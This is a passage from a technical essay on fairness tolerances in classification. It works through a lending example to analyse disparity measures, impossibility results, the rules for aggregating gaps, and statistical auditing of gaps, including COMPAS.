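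The first two terms arise because the lender treats people with the same outcome differently in the two groups. The last term would remain even if the lender stopped doing so. If it approved 75% of repayers and 17.5% of defaulters in each group, DD would still be 0.115. The exact split is partly a convention, since using group 0's rates instead of the averages would make the last term 0.11, and using group 1's would make it 0.12. The last term also depends on the recorded base rates of 0.60 and 0.40, so someone who thinks biased records produce the difference between them has no reason to accept 0.115 as free of unfairness.

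The factor T̄ − F̄ measures how well the decisions separate repayers from defaulters. It is 1 for a lender with perfect foresight and 0 for one that decides by lottery. When base rates differ, all three gaps can be zero only if T̄ = F̄. Since DO and PD are then also zero, a repayer in either group has no better chance of a loan than a defaulter.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) describe the same conflict for average risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They do not mention the exception for scores that fail to separate the two outcomes, but it matters little in practice because such a score would be of little use.

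A lender can still close any two of the gaps. The next table shows what happens to the remaining gap when the average true and false positive rates stay at 0.75 and 0.175.

| Gaps at zero | Remaining gap | What the lender does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DO and PD | DD = +0.115 | Approves 52% of group 1 and 40.5% of group 0 |
| DD and DO | PD = −0.23 | Approves 6% of defaulters in group 1 and 29% in group 0 |
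| DD and PD | DO = −0.23 | Approves 63.5% of repayers in group 1 and 86.5% in group 0 |

Which gap to leave open depends on whom it harms. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, imagine a high school that uses a classifier to offer tutoring to students at risk of failing. Its administrators want the classifier to select privileged and underprivileged students at the same rate, and to miss no larger a share of those who badly need help in one group than in the other. If the two groups' risks differ, the school can meet both goals only by accepting different false positive rates. More students in one group would then get tutoring they did not need, which is a much smaller harm than missing a student who did.

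### All three gaps within a tolerance

A tolerance makes the conflict less severe. Rearranging the equation gives

(π₁ − π₀)(T̄ − F̄) = DD − π̄·DO − (1 − π̄)·PD

If no gap is larger than δ, the right-hand side cannot exceed δ + π̄δ + (1 − π̄)δ, which is 2δ. All three gaps can therefore be within δ only if

|π₁ − π₀| × |T̄ − F̄| ≤ 2δ

For the lender's average rates, the left-hand side is 0.115, so δ must be at least 0.0575. The lender therefore cannot meet a common tolerance of 0.05 unless it becomes worse at separating repayers from defaulters. T̄ − F̄ would have to fall from 0.575 to 0.50 or less, or to 0.20 or less for a tolerance of 0.02.

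When the rates just meet the limit, at δ = 0.0575, DD must be +0.0575 and both DO and PD must be −0.0575. Group 1 then gets loans more often overall, even though group 0 gets them more often among repayers and among defaulters. The lender satisfies all three limits by favouring a different group depending on the measure. The inequality is necessary but not sufficient, because the lender may not have the information it would need to reach these rates.

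### Calibrated scores

Kleinberg and colleagues prove a different impossibility, for risk scores instead of decisions. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among people in either group with a score of 0.7, 70% turn out to have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: people whose outcome is 1 have the same average score in both groups.
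- Balance for the negative class: people whose outcome is 0 have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions are the score versions of equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. In the dispute over COMPAS, critics appealed to balance and defenders to calibration.

The proof is short. If scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who would repay. Let x be the average score of defaulters and y the average score of repayers. By the balance conditions these are the same in both groups, so for base rates of 0.60 and 0.40

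0.4x + 0.6y = 0.6

0.6x + 0.4y = 0.4

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and would have other solutions. So the three conditions can all hold only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

If the lender with evenly spread probabilities gives each applicant their true probability of repaying as a score, the score is calibrated, but its averages still differ between groups among applicants with the same outcome. Repayers average 0.69 in group 1 and 0.53 in group 0, while defaulters average 0.47 in group 1 and 0.31 in group 0.

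Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version. They let each condition fail by a relative error of up to ε, so with ε = 0.05 an average score of 0.80 in one group may go with anything from 0.76 to 0.84 in the other. They define

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + ¾)

and show that either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or the average score of people with outcome 1 is at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups. For base rates that differ by 0.20, this has the following consequences.

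| ε | f(ε) | What the theorem requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | Repayers' average score must be at least 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.105 | Repayers' average score must be at least 0.895 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | Nothing, because 0.20 is less than 0.32 |

The impossibility thus survives in approximate form, but the restriction weakens quickly as ε grows.

### Many possibilities at small tolerances

Bell and colleagues study the space that a tolerance opens up. They argue that practitioners rarely need exactly equal rates, and they look for combinations in which false positive rates, false negative rates and precision are all nearly equal. Their starting point is an equation from Alexandra Chouldechova. If v is a group's precision,

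F = π/(1 − π) × (1 − v)/v × T

The equation follows from counting approved defaulters in two ways. Its first factor is the odds of repayment, 1.5 in group 1 and 0.67 in group 0. If both groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, the false positive rate in group 1 must therefore be 2.25 times the rate in group 0, unless both are zero.

A fixed ratio still allows a small difference when both rates are low. With a precision of 0.93 and a true positive rate of 0.75 in each group, the false positive rates are about 0.085 and 0.038, a gap of 0.047. The lender would meet a tolerance of 0.05 on all three measures. If it also lets the true positive rate and precision differ between groups within that tolerance, its precision can be lower. For example, it could approve 420 repayers and 60 defaulters in group 1, and 150 repayers and 31 defaulters in group 0. DO is then −0.05, PD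 is +0.047 and the precision gap is +0.046.

However, the lender cannot simply choose these numbers. In group 0 it now approves 140 repayers and 45 defaulters, and it would have to approve more repayers and fewer defaulters. Moving the cut-off can't do both, so the lender would need better information about group 0.

To see how common such combinations are, Bell and colleagues used a computer to list all the whole-percentage rates that satisfy the equation in both groups. Across all pairs of base rates, the number of solutions rises from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 0.10. At a tolerance of 0.05, they find many solutions where base rates differ by less than 0.20, especially when both are near 50%. Part of this pattern may come from rounding, because the program accepts only whole percentages that fit the equation exactly. A base rate of 50% yields whole percentages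 far more often than one of 41%.

Bell and colleagues then used real data on exams, loans, diabetes and American census records. For 32 combinations of an outcome and a sensitive attribute, they used an optimiser to try to select a given number of people while keeping the groups' false positive rates, false negative rates and precision close. The optimiser succeeded for at least one number of people in 29 of the 32 combinations. It failed for a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones. For long journeys to work in New York, where base rates by race ranged from 49% to 69%, it succeeded when selecting between 5% and 55% of people.

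The optimiser had access to everyone's true outcome, which no real classifier has. These results show that suitable selections exist, but Bell and colleagues leave open how to train a model that makes them.

The findings of Bell and colleagues are compatible with the approximate impossibility theorem. At ε = 0.05 the theorem places no restriction on groups whose base rates differ by less than 0.32, and Bell and colleagues are most hopeful about differences of about 0.10 to 0.20. Kleinberg and colleagues show that tolerances very close to zero require nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates, but Bell and colleagues are interested in tolerances of several percentage points. The conditions also differ, since calibration has to hold at every score, while equal precision concerns only the people who get a positive decision.

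Their optimism does not carry over to selection rates. In the example with 420 and 150 approved repayers, DD is still 0.118. Accuracy makes a useful comparison, because Bell and colleagues also study limits on DO, PD and the gap in accuracy. The same algebra as before gives the condition

|π₁ − π₀| × |F̄ − M̄| ≤ 2δ

where M̄ is the average false negative rate, the share of repayers whom the lender refuses. An accurate classifier has low rates of both kinds, so F̄ and M̄ are close together and the condition is easy to meet. For the lender's average rates, δ need only be 0.0075. With DD in place of the accuracy gap, the condition restricts T̄ − F̄, which is large for exactly the classifiers a lender would want. Better prediction therefore helps to reconcile error rates with accuracy, but makes it harder to reconcile them with equal selection rates.

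### Why the largest gap

Zeng and colleagues combine several gaps with one rule. If Dis_k is the k-th gap and there are K of them, a classifier f is within the tolerance when

max |Dis_k(f)| ≤ δ

The left-hand side is the maximum absolute disparity, which for equalized odds is max(|DO|, |PD|). The lender's value is 0.10, the larger of 0.10 and 0.05, so it meets a tolerance of 0.10 but not one of 0.05. If the rule also covers DD, the value rises to 0.19.

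There are several other ways to combine two gaps, and they disagree about simple cases.

| DO and PD | Signed average | Sum of sizes | Average size | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +0.12 and −0.12 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| +0.10 and +0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| +0.19 and +0.01 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The signed average fails badly when the gaps have opposite signs. With a DO of +0.12 and a PD of −0.12, the lender refuses more repayers in group 0 and also approves more defaulters there. Its predictions are worse for group 0 in both respects, yet the signed average is zero. The gaps do offset each other in the selection rates, because the linking equation contains a weighted average of them, but a repayer who was refused a loan gains nothing when the lender approves someone else who will default.

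The sum and the average size avoid this problem, but both are the same for the last two rows. If a regulator limits the average size to 0.10, one of two gaps can reach 0.20 if the other is zero, and one of ten gaps could reach 1 if the rest are zero. A lender could also lower its average, but not its maximum, by adding a measure on which it does well. For example, DO and PD average 0.075 in size, and including the lender's accuracy gap of 0.01 reduces the average to 0.053.

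The best argument for using the maximum is that it limits every gap on the list. If the maximum is 0.05, no gap exceeds 0.05, so a person harmed by one kind of mistake does not have to accept good results on another kind as compensation.

Zeng and colleagues also use the fact that |DO| ≤ δ is equivalent to two inequalities, DO ≤ δ and −DO ≤ δ. K gaps therefore produce 2K inequalities, or four for equalized odds. Each is linear in the classifier's decisions, so the lowest achievable error is a convex function of the tolerance, whether there is one gap or several.

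This advantage is smaller than it looks, because a limit on the average size of the gaps is also convex. For two gaps, either limit amounts to four linear inequalities. For ten gaps, writing out the limit on the average directly takes 1,024 inequalities, compared with 20 for the limit on the largest, but optimisers can avoid this by adding one extra variable per gap.

### How others combine the gaps

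Practice varies in how the gaps are combined. Zeng and colleagues cite Cho and others (2020) for measuring unfairness by differences, but cite no source for taking the maximum. Fairlearn's equalized-odds function returns the larger of the true positive and false positive differences. AI Fairness 360 has a similar function, but its better-known measures take the mean of the two gaps. Its average odds difference keeps the signs, so gaps of +0.12 and −0.12 give zero, while its average absolute odds difference drops them and gives 0.12.

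Fairlearn's documentation includes an example with 18 people in three groups, for which the function returns 1.0, the worst possible value. The groups' true positive rates differ by only 0.2, but their false positive rates differ by 1.0. The classifier gave a positive decision to both people with outcome 0 in one group, but not to the only such person in another. The function's result doesn't show which rate produced it or how few people were involved. Sampling error also tends to inflate the largest of several estimated gaps.

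Rosa, Drummond and Harandi (2022), in *A Differentiable Distance Approximation for Fairer Image Classification*, observe that papers combine equalized-odds gaps in different ways, and they report two versions. Both find the largest difference between any two groups for each true outcome. One then takes the maximum over outcomes, to show peak bias, and the other takes the average, to show the bias in most cases. The two can differ widely when there are many outcomes. If nine outcomes have a gap of 0.02 and a tenth has a gap of 0.30, the maximum is 0.30 and the average is 0.048.

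During training, Rosa and colleagues use another summary, the standard deviation of accuracy across groups, which is a weak substitute for equalized odds. With two outcomes that are equally common within each group, the difference in accuracy is half of DO − PD, so it is zero whenever DO and PD are equal, even if both are 0.30.

### What the maximum leaves out

The maximum ignores every gap except the largest. A lender with a DO of 0.10 and a PD of 0.10 has the same maximum as one with a DO of 0.10 and a PD of zero. This is a serious defect in a score for ranking classifiers. It matters less in a limit, which only has to separate acceptable classifiers from unacceptable ones. Even then, a lender that seeks the highest accuracy within the limit has no reason to shrink a gap that is already below δ. Publishing every gap beside the maximum would at least show which gaps remain and how large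 they are.

Using a common δ also treats different harms as equal. Suppose doctors screen 100,000 people in each of two groups for a cancer that 1% of them have. A gap of 0.05 in true positive rates means 50 more missed cancers in one group than in the other. The same gap in false positive rates means 4,950 more unnecessary follow-up tests. Few people would think these equally bad, and they might disagree about which is worse. Fairlearn recommends equalized odds for cases where true and false positives matter about equally, a condition that is hard to meet in medicine or criminal justice.

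The natural reply is to give each gap its own tolerance δ_k and require |Dis_k| ≤ δ_k. This is still a maximum rule, since it is the same as

max |Dis_k|/δ_k ≤ 1

and it still consists of 2K linear inequalities. A hospital could allow 0.01 for missed cancers and 0.05 for unnecessary tests.

Separate tolerances must be compatible with one another. By the linking equation, limits on all three gaps require

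δ_DD + π̄·δ_DO + (1 − π̄)·δ_PD ≥ |π₁ − π₀| × |T̄ − F̄|

At the lender's average rates, the right-hand side of the inequality is 0.115. If a regulator limits DO and PD to 0.03 each, it must allow a DD of at least 0.085 or accept less accurate decisions. Checking the inequality is quick and could prevent a regulator from writing a rule that only a much worse classifier can satisfy.

### Two gaps need two adjustments

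To limit one gap at the lowest error rate, the lender shifts both groups' cut-offs with a single number t. For equalized odds, Zeng and colleagues use two numbers, t₁ for DO and t₂ for PD. The lender approves an applicant if

η > ½ + (t₁/2)·w_DO + (t₂/2)·w_PD

where η is the applicant's probability of repaying and the w's are the weights given earlier for DO and PD. Because both weights are linear in η, the rule again reduces to one cut-off for each group. With the 1,500 applicants' group sizes and base rates, different choices of t₁ and t₂ give these cut-offs.

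| t₁ | t₂ | Cut-off in group 1 | Cut-off in group 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Either number alone moves the two cut-offs in opposite directions. Together, the numbers can also move both cut-offs in the same direction, as in the last row.

The lender may not need both t₁ and t₂. If its most accurate rule already meets both limits, t₁ and t₂ are zero. If not, it can find the most accurate rule that limits DO alone and check the resulting PD. If PD is also within δ, this is the most accurate rule that meets both limits, because adding a second limit can't improve accuracy. Otherwise, the lender can try the same with PD alone. If neither attempt works, it has to choose t₁ and t₂ so that each gap equals +δ or −δ. The four combinations of signs and the three simpler outcomes make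 up the seven cases in Zeng and colleagues' proof.

In the February 2024 version, Zeng and colleagues state that such cut-offs are optimal at any positive tolerance. This can't be true of every population. Suppose half of each group would repay. The lender can predict repayment almost perfectly in group 1, but in group 0 it knows only probabilities that range evenly from 0.3 to 0.7. The lender's most accurate rule has a DO of about +0.4 and a PD of about −0.4.

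With δ = 0.05, if the lender uses a single cut-off in each group, it must approve either very few people or nearly everybody, and its error rate is at least 44.6%. A randomized rule lowers the error rate to 37.5%, with both gaps 0.05 in size. Under this rule, the lender keeps a cut-off of 0.5 in group 0, and in group 1 it approves a random 65% of the near-certain repayers and a random 35% of the near-certain defaulters. Hardt and colleagues' method for exact equalized odds allows this kind of randomization.

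It is also a case of levelling down, because every decision in group 0 stays the same while the lender refuses people in group 1 who it knows would repay and lends to others in that group who it knows would default. To fix this, the lender needs better information about group 0, which no choice of tolerance or aggregation rule can provide.

### More than two groups

With several groups, we must choose which pairs to compare. Zeng and colleagues compare every group with one reference group and require equal selection rates. Each group a then has its own cut-off, ½ + t_a/(2p_a), where p_a is its share of the population and the numbers t_a add up to zero. The choice of reference group makes no difference here, because groups that have the same selection rate as the reference group also have the same rate as each other.

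Once there is a tolerance, whether a classifier passes can depend on which group is the reference. Suppose δ is 0.05 and groups A, B and C have selection rates of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.45. With A as the reference, both comparisons pass, although B and C differ by 0.10, or 2δ. With B as the reference, the comparison with C fails. A lender could therefore pass by choosing a reference group whose rate is in the middle.

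Yang and colleagues extend the theory to tolerances by comparing each group with the whole population and limiting the largest deviation to δ. Their optimal rule has one adjustment number per group. Comparing with the population avoids having to choose an arbitrary reference, but two groups on opposite sides of the population rate can still differ by up to 2δ.

Fairlearn's default, the highest rate minus the lowest, covers every pair of groups. Covering every pair need not make the limit harder to enforce. Eight groups have 28 pairs, and limiting each pair separately takes 56 inequalities. The lender can get the same result with 16 inequalities by requiring all eight rates to lie in some interval of width δ, with one extra variable for the interval's lower end. Requiring every group to be within δ/2 of a reference group would also keep every pair within δ, but it is stricter than necessary.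 At δ = 0.05, it would reject rates of 0.50 and 0.54 if one of them were the reference, even though they differ by only 0.04.

### Several attributes

People belong to groups of several kinds at once. Yang and colleagues distinguish independent fairness, which checks each attribute separately, from intersectional fairness, which checks every combination of attributes. The two checks can give very different results. Suppose the four groups in this table are the same size.

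| Selection rate | Under 40 | 40 and over | Both ages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Women | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Both sexes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Men and women get loans at equal rates, and so do younger and older people, but the rate for younger men and older women is 0.20 lower than the rate for younger women and older men.

Intersectional limits give stronger protection than limits on single attributes. The rate for all women is a weighted average of the rates for younger and older women, so it lies between them. The same is true for men. If no two of the four groups (younger women, older women, younger men and older men) differ by more than δ, then men and women can't differ by more than δ. This also holds for true and false positive rates.

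But the number of groups grows quickly when attributes are combined. Zeng and colleagues note that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission recognises 11 types of discrimination. Even if each involved only two categories, the combinations would form 2,048 groups, and many of these would have few or no members in any real set of applicants.

Bell and colleagues point out that the largest difference in base rates between intersectional groups is at least as large as the difference between the broader groups they make up, and usually larger. By the linking equation, a larger difference in base rates requires a larger tolerance if the gaps in selection rates and error rates are all to stay within it. Suppose men and women have base rates of 0.55 and 0.45, while the two intersectional groups furthest apart have base rates of 0.65 and 0.35. If T̄ − F̄ is 0.575 in both comparisons, the smallest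 possible common tolerance rises from about 0.03 to about 0.09.

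## What a finite sample can show about a gap

Accuracy is one reason to allow a tolerance. Another is that nobody can confirm from a finite sample that a gap is exactly zero. The lender's demographic disparity (DD) of 0.19 is exact for its 1,500 applicants, but a regulator usually wants to know how the same rule treats applicants in general. For that purpose the 1,500 are a sample, and another 1,500 people from the same two populations would have produced a slightly different gap.

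Exact parity can be impossible even among the applicants on file. With 1,000 applicants in group 1 and 500 in group 0, the lender could approve half of each group. If one more person from group 1 applied, that group would have 1,001 members, which shares no factor with 500 other than 1. The approval rates could then be equal only if the lender approved everybody or nobody.

### Margins of error

The standard error is roughly the typical distance between the observed gap and the true one. For rates r₁ and r₀ among n₁ and n₀ people,

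SE = √( r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₀(1 − r₀)/n₀ )

If applicants are independent of one another, the observed gap lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true gap in about 95% of samples. For the lender this gives the following intervals.

| Gap | People counted in groups 1 and 0 | Standard error | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DD | 1,000 and 500 | 0.027 | 0.19 ± 0.052 |
| DO | 600 and 200 | 0.036 | 0.10 ± 0.071 |
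| PD | 400 and 300 | 0.029 | 0.05 ± 0.056 |

The margins for disparity of opportunity (DO) and predictive disparity (PD) are wider than one would expect from a sample of 1,500 applicants, because each gap uses only some of them. DO depends on the 800 applicants who repaid. Only 200 of these belong to group 0, and they account for about 80% of the squared standard error. Doubling the data on group 0 would therefore reduce the margin for DO from 0.071 to 0.055, while doubling the data on group 1 would reduce it only to 0.067.

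When both rates are near one half, a margin of ±0.05 needs about 770 people in each group. A margin of ±0.01 needs about 19,200, since a margin one-fifth as wide needs 25 times as many people. For DO, only people with a true outcome of 1 count toward these numbers. If 1% of patients have a cancer, doctors screening for it would need about 77,000 patients per group to find 770 with the disease.

Sampling noise gives only limited support for a tolerance. The margin of error shrinks as data accumulate, so a lender with a million applicants in each group can't blame sampling noise for a gap of 0.05. Someone who thinks only exact parity is fair can also keep that standard and treat the margin as a limit on what an audit can prove.

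The argument does work against using a statistical test of exact parity to decide who passes an audit. A lender with a true gap of 0.002 would usually fail such a test with a million people in each group, while a lender with a true gap of 0.10 would usually pass with 100 in each. For the same nonzero gap, a lender with more data would be more likely to fail.

### Why absolute gaps come out too large

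Noise raises a signed gap as often as it lowers it, but when the true gap is zero, noise can only raise the absolute gap. The absolute gap then averages about 0.8 standard errors (exactly √(2/π)). If the lender approved half of each group in the long run, its observed absolute DD would still average 0.022. This bias is small when the true gap is several standard errors from zero, so it hardly affects the lender's 0.19.

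Taking the largest of several gaps adds to the bias. If two gaps are both truly zero and come from different people, the larger absolute value averages

0.8 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

If the lender's true DO and PD were both zero, the larger of the two observed gaps, in absolute value, would still average 0.037 given their standard errors. A regulator who failed every lender whose larger observed gap exceeded 0.05 would fail a lender of this size about 24% of the time even if both true gaps were zero. With ten independent gaps that are all truly zero and have the same standard error, the largest observed gap averages about 1.9 standard errors in absolute value.

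In a simulation by Zeng and colleagues, trained classifiers aimed at exact parity had an average DD of 0.013 on 5,000 test people. If 70% of those people belonged to group 1, noise in the test sample alone would produce an average DD of about 0.012.

The spread of the results supports the same reading. At nonzero targets, DD varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.017. If the gaps at δ = 0 varied around zero by the same amount, their absolute values would have an average of 0.014 and a standard deviation of 0.010. The reported values are 0.013 and 0.010. The 0.013 is therefore almost certainly an average of absolute gaps, and it gives no reason to think that the classifiers favoured one group. Averaging the signed gaps would have made this clear. The averages for DO (0.017) and PD (0.020) fit the same pattern.

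### How closely classifiers hit their targets

Zeng and colleagues also trained neural networks on real data, 50 times for each setting, with a new random split into training and test data each time. The table gives the average DD for some of their targets.

| Data and target δ | Changing the training mix | Reweighting mistakes | Moving the cut-offs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult, 0 | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.006 |
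| Adult, 0.08 | 0.075 | 0.079 | 0.082 |
| Adult, 0.16 | 0.154 | 0.159 | 0.158 |
| COMPAS, 0 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.030 |
| COMPAS, 0.06 | 0.056 | 0.087 | 0.062 |
| COMPAS, 0.12 | 0.111 | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| COMPAS, 0.24 | 0.227 | 0.229 | 0.233 |

At nonzero targets, most averages are within about 0.01 of the target, and the clearest miss is 0.087 for a target of 0.06. On a third dataset, about law school admissions, every average is within 0.005 of its nonzero target if the printed targets of 0.0016, 0.48 and 0.64 are misprints for 0.016, 0.048 and 0.064. Noise can explain most of the 0.03 gap on COMPAS at δ = 0, since gaps on that dataset varied between runs by 0.03 to 0.05 at other targets.

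We can infer little about any single classifier from an average gap that meets the target. On COMPAS with a target of 0.12, moving the cut-offs gave an average gap of 0.116 across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.037. If the results were roughly bell-shaped, nearly half of the runs exceeded 0.12. Some of that variation comes from the test samples and some from real differences between the trained classifiers, and the published averages don't separate the two.

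### Aiming below the limit

A lender that sets its cut-offs to give a gap of exactly δ in its own sample should expect the true gap to exceed δ about half the time, so it needs a safety margin. The true gap will typically differ from the sample gap by about one standard error. To keep the true gap below 0.05 with 95% probability, the lender should aim 1.645 standard errors lower. With 15,000 applicants, ten times as many as it has, the target would be about 0.036. In the earlier example with evenly spread probabilities of repayment, this lower target would raise the error rate by about 0.1 percentage points.

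With only 1,500 applicants, no target is low enough, because even if the lender set the target at zero, the true gap would exceed 0.05 in one direction or the other about 7% of the time.

Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, protect the limit differently. They look for a minimax method, which has the best worst-case guarantee across a broad class of populations. Their classifier places a narrow band around each group's estimated cut-off. The lender approves everyone above the band, refuses everyone below it, and can approve people inside it at random, with a probability that brings the estimated gap to δ. The band matters most when many applicants have almost the same chance of repaying, because a tiny error in the cut-off would otherwise change the decision for all of them.

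A wider band makes a violation less likely but makes accuracy improve more slowly as data accumulate. Zeng and colleagues prove that, with a wide enough band and enough data, DD exceeds δ by at most a term of order 1/√n, except with a small probability that the user chooses. The theorem doesn't specify the constant in that term, so a lender with 1,500 applicants can't use it to calculate how far DD might exceed δ.

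In Zeng and colleagues' simulation with δ = 0, the average gap fell from 0.066 with 100 training examples to 0.035 with 400, 0.020 with 1,600 and 0.010 with 12,800. Quadrupling the data roughly halved the gap, which is consistent with the theorem. But the last figure is oddly small, because the test samples they describe, of 1,000 people, should by themselves produce an average absolute gap of about 0.025. They probably measured the gap in some less noisy way.

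On the Adult data, their method produced average gaps 0.004 to 0.007 below each nonzero target. Two rival methods that control the gap only through a tuning parameter still had average gaps of 0.039 and 0.055 at the strongest settings tried. The minimax method reduced the gap to 0.008.

### Nonzero, too large, or small enough

With a tolerance of 0.05, an auditor can try to show that a gap is nonzero, that it exceeds 0.05, or that it is within 0.05. Each claim needs different evidence, and failing to show one does not establish another.

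The lender's DO of 0.10 is clearly nonzero, since its 95% interval starts at 0.029. To show that it exceeds the tolerance of 0.05 with a 5% risk of error, the auditor would subtract 1.645 standard errors, which gives 0.040. That is below the tolerance, so the auditor cannot show a violation. The data are also consistent with a DO of 0.16, so the auditor cannot show that the gap is within the tolerance either. For PD, the auditor cannot show that the gap is nonzero, that it exceeds the tolerance, or that it is within the tolerance.

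Showing that a gap is small enough requires an equivalence test. The range from 1.645 standard errors below the observed gap to 1.645 above it must lie between −0.05 and 0.05. If the true gap is zero and rates are near one half, a lender needs about 1,700 people per group for an 80% chance of passing. If the true gap is 0.04, it needs about 31,000, because it has to distinguish 0.04 from 0.05.

### Certification and screening

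Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, design tests for gaps that may be too large. The auditor first decides which direction would be harmful, and then tests

H₀: 0 ≤ gap ≤ δ against H₁: gap > δ

A gap in the opposite direction needs a separate test. Tang and colleagues distinguish certification from screening. Certification supports a formal finding of a violation, so false findings must be rare. Screening gives an early warning, and missing a real problem there may be worse than a false alarm.

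The certification test uses empirical likelihood, which doesn't assume a particular distribution. The auditor starts with equal weights on everyone in the sample and changes them as little as possible until the weighted gap equals δ. The more the weights have to change, the stronger the evidence that the true gap isn't δ. An observed gap at or below δ never counts as a violation. In large samples, the risk of wrongly certifying a violation is 5% if the true gap is exactly δ, and it falls towards zero if the true gap is smaller.

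Repeating the test for every possible tolerance gives a lower confidence bound, the smallest gap that the data do not rule out. If the bound is above δ, the auditor certifies a violation. If it lies between zero and δ, the data give evidence of a gap but not of a violation. By the simpler formula above, the lower bound for the lender's DO is 0.040 at 95% confidence and 0.053 at 90%, so the auditor could certify a violation of a 0.05 limit only at 90% confidence.

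The screening tests are less convincing. The auditor splits a group into two halves and pairs each person in one half with a person in the other. The test uses the sums of the pairs, which carry information about the gap, only if they suggest a gap clearly above δ. It always uses the differences within pairs, which carry no information about the gap because both people come from the same group. These differences trigger an alert for about 5% of groups, however small the gap is.

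With the settings in Tang and colleagues' simulations, the more sensitive version raises an alert 12.6% of the time when the true gap is exactly δ. Their large-sample formulas imply that an ordinary one-sided test with the same alert rate at δ would detect more violations and raise fewer alerts when the true gap is below δ. Screening is sensible, but an auditor can do it by running the certification test at a lower confidence level.

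### Two audits of COMPAS

Tang and colleagues apply their tests to Broward County defendants with a COMPAS score of 5 or more, which they treat as a high-risk label. They measure the gap in precision rather than PD. Precision is the share of these defendants who reoffended, and the gap is precision for Black defendants minus precision for white defendants.

At 90% confidence, the certification test gives a lower bound of 0.0251, and the two screening tests give 0.0209 and 0.0235. With a tolerance of 0.01, Tang and colleagues certify a violation at both 90% and 95% confidence. With a tolerance of 0.03 on the same data, they certify no violation, and neither screening test raises an alert.

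A high-risk label was more often right for Black defendants than for white defendants, which supports the developers' claim that precision was no lower for Black defendants.

Earlier in the year, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, computed two-sided intervals for the same gap, from 0.022 to 0.055 at 90% confidence and from 0.018 to 0.058 at 95%. They also describe a test for a tolerance range with separate lower and upper ends:

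ε₁ ≤ gap ≤ ε₂

The range does not have to be symmetric around zero. A regulator more worried about group 0 than group 1 could allow the lender's DD to be between −0.10 and +0.05, and the auditor would look for evidence that it falls outside that range.

Both audits probably overstate their precision, because they treat the white defendants' rate as known although they estimate it from the same data. The 95% interval implies a standard error of about 0.010. But both papers describe a sample of 2,174 Black and white defendants with the high-risk label. If about 60% of them reoffended, the standard error of the gap is at least about 0.021, however the defendants are split between the two groups. The lower bound would then be roughly 0.01 at 90% confidence and well below 0.01 at 95%, so even the certificate for a tolerance of 0.01 is in doubt.

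### Small groups and the burden of proof

A tolerance can leave gaps that affect small groups unflagged, because violations are hardest to prove in those groups. Suppose rates are near one half, the true gap is 0.10, the tolerance is 0.05, and group 1 is very large. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false finding will almost certainly prove the violation if group 0 has 4,000 members. The chance of proving it falls to 64% with 400 members and 16% with 40.

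A simulation by Tang and colleagues shows the same problem. They divided 1,000 people among 26 groups, or about 38 per group, and measured an outcome with a standard deviation of 1. When every group exceeded the tolerance by 0.05, the certification test detected 1% of the violations. It detected 12% when the excess was 0.20 and 91% when it was 0.50. The more sensitive screening test detected 16%, 46% and 95% at the same excesses. But when every group was exactly at the tolerance, the screening test wrongly flagged at least one group in 90% of audits, compared with 5% for the certification test.

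Very large gaps can be detected even in small groups. In the COMPAS data, Tang and colleagues certify that precision for white women over 45, a group of 27 people, was at least 0.12 below the average for everyone with a high-risk label. They examined many subgroups without adjusting these bounds for the number of comparisons, so some findings may be due to chance.

Much of the objection is really about who has to prove what. The lender's results under a tolerance of 0.05 depend on the rule.

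| Rule | DD = 0.19 | DO = 0.10 | PD = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The observed gap must be within 0.05 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| A critic must prove that the gap exceeds 0.05 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The lender must prove that the gap is within 0.05 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang and colleagues put the burden of proof on the critic and set no tolerance. They issue a "certificate of fairness" whenever the confidence interval contains zero. The lender's PD would earn one, although the interval extends to 0.106. Its DO would not, but it would if the same rates came from a sample of 150 applicants, because the margin would then be about ±0.22. A lender could therefore improve its chances by giving the auditor less data. It would be more accurate to report such a result as "no evidence of a gap".

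Placing the burden of proof on the lender reverses the incentive, since more data would help a fair lender pass. The lender also keeps the records and can collect more, while a refused applicant usually sees only one decision. But this rule can be impossible to satisfy. If group 0 has 40 members, even an observed gap of zero is consistent with a true gap of 0.13. The lender would need about 270 members of group 0 before an observed gap of zero could show that the true gap is within a tolerance of 0.05. A lender with 1,500 applicants and a true gap of zero would pass only about 14% of the time. Some lenders might respond by avoiding places where small groups live.

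An auditor can reduce the problem by treating an alert in a small group as a reason to read the individual files, and by pooling several years of decisions. But a lender that sees 40 applicants from a group each year would need ten years to pool 400, and by then it would probably have replaced the classifier.

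## How large a tolerance, and who decides

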